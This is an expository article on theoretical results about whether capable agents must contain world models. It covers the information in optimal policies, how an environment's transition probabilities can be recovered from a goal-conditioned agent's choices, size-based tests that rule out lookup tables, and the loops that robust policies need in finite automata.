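A full description of the three-room environment takes far more than 3 bits. Each of the six combinations of room and action has three transition probabilities that add up to 1, so two of them are free, giving 12 numbers in all. An environment with n states and m actions has n × m × (n − 1) free transition probabilities. For 10,000 states and four actions, that is about 400 million, while the optimal policy takes 20,000 bits. At 8 bits each, the probabilities would take 160,000 times as much space as the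 policy.

The policy leaves out so much because it records only which action is best. The entry for room 2 would be the same if "right" led to room 3 with probability 0.11 instead of 0.7, as long as "right" was still the better action.

The figure n log₂ m is also the size of the policy table in bits. A deterministic policy cannot carry more information than its table can hold, and Harwood and colleagues prove that this limit holds for every probability distribution over environments. Under the uniform distribution, the optimal policy's table reaches the limit, so no part of it is redundant. The table needs no structure beyond being optimal to do this. They call the result a lower bound on the "implicit world model" that optimality requires, and say that it does not specify the model's form. Only someone who knows the reward and knows that the policy is optimal can extract the information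 from the table.

The exact figure holds for any probability distribution that doesn't change when someone relabels the actions, but people usually have expectations about what the actions do. Suppose the controls in each room of the corridor work normally with probability 0.9 and are reversed otherwise, independently of the other rooms. The optimal policy then gives about 0.47 bits of information per room, or 1.4 bits in total instead of 3. Someone who already knows the environment learns nothing from the policy.

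Environments drawn from the uniform distribution are also strange because no action reliably leads to a particular state. With 10,000 states, even the most likely result of an action typically has a probability of only about 0.1%. If there are four actions and the states' rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the optimal policy earns an average of about 0.503 per step, and the worst possible policy about 0.497. Every policy is therefore within about 1.2% of the optimum, including one chosen without any information about the environment. The theorem covers only exactly optimal policies, and Harwood and colleagues leave near-optimal ones to later work. In environments like these, near-optimality would imply nothing about what the policy contains.

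### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) show how to work out an environment's transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that can pursue many different goals. They argue that a sufficiently general agent must learn a model of its environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal representation of the world, because the world is its own best model.

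The agent has a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal and the history so far and gives an action. A goal can require something to be true now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can also combine in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have the goal of either repairing a machine through a series of steps or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. Its choice is evidence about which option is more likely to succeed. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

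The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps.
- The agent observes the state and doesn't choose its actions at random.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

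Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with probability 0.7 on each push. An investigator who wants to find this probability without touching the door gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. The robot must press a green or a red button and then push the door ten times. If it presses green, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. Because the robot can always return to the door, its only uncertainty is how often the door will open, so the button it presses shows which outcome it is betting on.

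| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Button an optimal robot presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | green |

The investigator repeats the question for each k from 0 to 9 and notes where the robot switches from red to green. An optimal robot switches at k = 7 only if the probability of the door opening is between about 0.645 and 0.741. More pushes narrow this range. The investigator can build a model of the whole environment by doing the same for every other state, action and next state.

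A robot that isn't optimal can press the wrong button, but only when the two chances are similar. With δ = 0.5, the button it presses must have at least half the chance of the better one. At k = 5, red has an 85% chance and green 15%, so the robot must press red. At k = 6, green has more than half the chance of red, so the robot can press either button. It may therefore press the wrong button at k = 6 and k = 7, but it presses the right one at every other k.

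Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated probability P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) sets out a version of the procedure in which each push adds two steps to the goal, one for the push and one for its result, and the opening action adds another. Ten pushes therefore give a goal of depth 21. For an optimal robot and N pushes, the bound on the error is √(P(1 − P)/N), which is also the typical error from pushing the door N times and counting the results.

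| Probability | Pushes in the goal | δ | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 0 | 0.145 |
| 0.7 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.014 |
| 0.7 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.046 |
| 0.7 | 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.014 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.001 |

An agent whose chance of success may be only a tenth of the best possible still reveals an accurate model if it can pursue goals ten times as long. In the last row, the bound is as large as the probability itself. Such an agent may have no useful estimate of a rare event's probability, and Richens and colleagues accept that agents of limited ability need to learn only the more common transitions. In their experiments, the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as agents learned to handle deeper goals. The researchers also report recovering accurate models from agents that strongly violated the competence assumption.

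Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the next step, its policy puts no useful bound on any transition probability, even if the agent is optimal for every one-step goal. Its choices show which action is more likely to produce a result, but not by how much. The goals about the door do give a useful bound because they compare the unknown probability with a known number, k out of ten.

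### Weaker assumptions

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to agents that don't observe the full state. If the agent chooses at random, δ must be below 0.5. An agent that chooses between the two buttons by tossing a fair coin always has an overall success chance of 50%, which is at least half of the best possible chance. With δ = 0.5 or more, this agent would count as competent, although its choices contain no information about the door.

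Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals that the agent must handle. A goal such as "at most seven openings in ten pushes" is a long list of alternatives, since 968 of the 1,024 possible sequences of results qualify. The number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially, like 2^(2ⁿ). Cifuentes proves a version in which every goal has only two alternatives, so the number of goals grows only exponentially, and the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) recovers the probabilities of single transitions from an agent competent at only a limited set of goals.

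The kind of goal used in the theorem of Richens and colleagues remains a weakness. Harwood, Faustino and Altair find these goals unnatural, and point out that succeeding at them amounts to modelling the individual transition probabilities. One such goal would be to bet correctly on how many times out of ten a door will open, which few people need a robot to do. A robot could be excellent at repairs but bad at such bets, and the theorem would not apply to it. The theorem applies better to an agent that can follow almost any instruction, because that would include making these bets.

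### Why the theorem also applies to a table

Richens and colleagues treat the agent purely as a function from histories and goals to actions, so their theorem holds however the agent computes this function. The investigator would get the same answers from a table with a row for every combination of history and goal. An environment with three states and two actions has 18 transition probabilities. With ten questions for each, the procedure reads only 180 rows, though the table needs many more to carry out the goals.

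The table therefore contains the information about the environment, but nothing in the table uses it to make a prediction. The investigator does that by finding where the answers switch and calculating which probability explains the switch. Richens and colleagues say that learning such a policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model, and the proof supports no more than that. It shows that a general agent needs this information, but not that the agent has a component that it consults before acting to predict the next state, which is what Altair means by a world model.

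For practical agents, the size of the table helps to close this gap. The number of goals grows so fast with their depth that a table for all of them soon becomes impossible to store. An agent that handles them all with limited memory must use a more compact method, but not every compact policy includes a model or a search.

### Programs too short to be tables

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (Harwood, 2025) uses this point about size to test whether a program is a lookup table. Suppose a program appends a thousand zeros to any string. A lookup table must store every input-output pair it gets right, so it grows with the number of pairs, whereas a program that computes the answer stays the same length however many strings people try it on. If the program is shorter than the smallest possible table for the pairs it gets right, it can't be a table.

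The table need not store strings in full, because a separate routine can translate between the strings and short codes. Harwood finds the smallest table as follows:

1. Count every input and every output as an entry, and let M be the total number of entries. If the string numbered i appears nᵢ times and its code has ℓᵢ bits, the table takes Σ nᵢℓᵢ bits.
2. The codes can't all be short, because the program has to tell where one ends and the next begins. This is possible only if Σ 2^(−ℓᵢ) is at most 1, a condition known as the Kraft–McMillan inequality.
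3. The total is smallest when each code has log₂(M/nᵢ) bits, so the most common strings get the shortest codes.
4. The table therefore takes at least Σ nᵢ log₂(M/nᵢ) bits. If no string appears twice, this is M log₂ M.

For example, a table that maps four different inputs to "yes" has eight entries, four of which are "yes". The code for "yes" needs log₂(8/4) = 1 bit and the code for each input needs log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the table takes 4 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 16 bits. With four different outputs, it would take 8 × 3 = 24 bits. A tester can therefore exclude a table faster by choosing inputs with many different outputs.

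For a program of one million bits, the equation M log₂ M = 1,000,000 gives M ≈ 62,750. Each input-output pair uses two entries, so the program can't be a pure lookup table if it gives the correct output for more than about 31,400 inputs, provided that all the inputs and outputs are different. The true limit is lower because the calculation leaves out the routines for searching and translating. Large neural networks need many more tests. The robot controllers that appeared to replay stored demonstrations have over 100 million parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, excluding a table by this method would take about 31 million distinct pairs.

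### Arrays, hashing and hybrids

The figures are different for policies because policies have few distinct outputs. With four equally common actions, each action needs a 3-bit code, and a one-million-bit program that chooses correctly in about 51,000 different situations can't be a table of this kind.

However, Harwood defines a lookup table as a program that stores representations of every input and searches through them. A table that lists actions in a fixed order of states doesn't need to store the states, because each action's position identifies its state. At 2 bits per action, a million bits hold 500,000 rows, nearly ten times as many as the bound allows. Policy tables usually have this form, so the test can rule out a table in Harwood's sense even when the program has a separate entry for every state.

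A commenter on Harwood's post raised the related problem that a program can answer every input however short its table is. It can choose the row with a hash function (a rule that turns any input into a row number), such as the input's remainder after division by the table's length. The commenter suggested counting only distinct outputs, and Harwood agreed that this is the limit that matters for ruling out any use of a table. This limit is almost useless for policies, because an agent with four actions has only four distinct outputs.

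Harwood replies that such hybrids are not pure tables. Suppose a program has to find the square of a number's last digit. It can isolate the last digit and look up the square in a table with ten rows. Each row serves many inputs, and the program works for every whole number because isolating the digit exploits a real regularity in the task. Harwood counts this as computing the function. The reply only partly covers the array, because turning a state into a position may exploit a regularity in how someone numbered the states, but not a regularity in which actions are best.

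Another commenter objected that computing a function is just a very good way of compressing its table. Harwood accepted that if two programs agree on every possible input, the difference between them hardly matters. But a table with fewer entries than there are possible inputs must fail on some of them, so the distinction helps predict what a program will do on inputs that nobody has tried. The commenter replied that which algorithm a program uses usually matters more than whether it is a table, and that nearly all real programs mix the two. Harwood did not substantively disagree.

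This last point limits how much the test can help with the agent structure problem. For example, in a corridor with 100,000 rooms and a reward at the right-hand end, a program that always goes right chooses correctly in every room. The program is far too short to be a table, but it has no model of the corridor and does no planning.

### Tables that run out of rows

Altair also suggests excluding tables by requiring policies to be robust. A finite table may work perfectly in one set of environments, but it has no rows for the situations that a larger set would add. Cross, a mathematician at Dovetail, works with a sequence of environments, each containing the one before. The agent can move from newer parts into older ones but not the other way. A policy's performance in each environment is the sum of its chances of success over all pairs of starting state and goal. Robustness is how fast this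 sum grows from one environment to the next.

Suppose an agent has to get home through a row of rooms. In odd-numbered rooms, "right" takes it one room closer to home, and in even-numbered rooms, "left" does. The wrong action leads to a dead end. Performance is the number of starting rooms from which the agent gets home.

| Policy | 100 rooms | 1,000 rooms | 1,000,000 rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
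| Always right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Table for journeys that start in the first 100 rooms, otherwise right | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Right in odd rooms, left in even rooms | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

A finite table needs a default action for situations it doesn't list. In this framework, each row contains the goal and the whole history, including the starting state, so a finite table covers only finitely many combinations of start and goal. For any other combination, the agent takes the default action at every step. The table's performance is therefore at most a constant plus the performance of the default action alone. If a policy's performance grows faster than that of every default action as the environments grow, the policy can't be a finite table.

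The argument depends on the table storing whole histories. Suppose "left" leads home from room 1 and "right" takes the agent one room closer from every other room. A table indexed by the current room can get the agent home from every room, however many there are, with a single row, "left in room 1", and "right" as the default. Always taking the same action would get the agent home from at most one room. This policy isn't a table in Cross's sense, because infinitely many histories end in room 1 and each would need its own row. The theorem therefore rules out tables of histories, but not the tables of states that most of reinforcement learning theory is about.

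### Loops in an automaton

To study the structure of robust policies, Cross assumes that a deterministic finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states, carries them out. The machine reads the goal and the history one symbol at a time, updates its state after each symbol, and takes the action attached to its final state. For the journey home through odd and even rooms, two states are enough if the history gives room numbers in binary and ends with the current room. The last digit is 1 if the room is odd and 0 if it is even, so the machine finishes in one state and goes right after a 1, and finishes in the other and goes left after a 0.

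The proof that a robust policy needs loops is short:

1. If only one action had infinitely many inputs, a finite table could list all the other inputs and use that action as its default. A policy that is more robust than every default action therefore has at least two actions with infinitely many inputs each.
2. For each of these actions, some inputs have more symbols than the machine has internal states, so the machine must return to an internal state that it has already been in.
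3. The path between the two visits is a loop. The machine can go around it any number of times and still finish with the same action.

Cross's proof shows that the machine has at least one of three features: two final states that have different actions and that it never leaves; a loop through more than one state; or a state that it can stay in for a while and then leave. The machine for a finite table needs none of these, since every long enough input can end in one state with the default action. Cross concludes that the machine must contain at least two distinct loops, one for each action, which is slightly too strong if taken literally. A machine with two states that switches between them after every symbol has a single loop, which passes through both actions.

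A loop is very little structure, showing only that the policy treats many inputs alike because they share a feature, such as a final digit, whereas a finite table lists its exceptions one by one. Cross describes this as far from what would make a policy an agent, and as a starting point for results about more powerful machines. A similar result holds for pushdown automata, which add a simple form of memory. More demanding environments might make it possible to prove that robust policies need a world model or a search process.

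The rule for odd and even rooms is one of Harwood's hybrids because it divides the room number by two and uses the remainder to look up the action in a table with two rows. It gets the agent home from any distance, but if someone reversed the controls in every room, it would always send the agent to a dead end on the first step.
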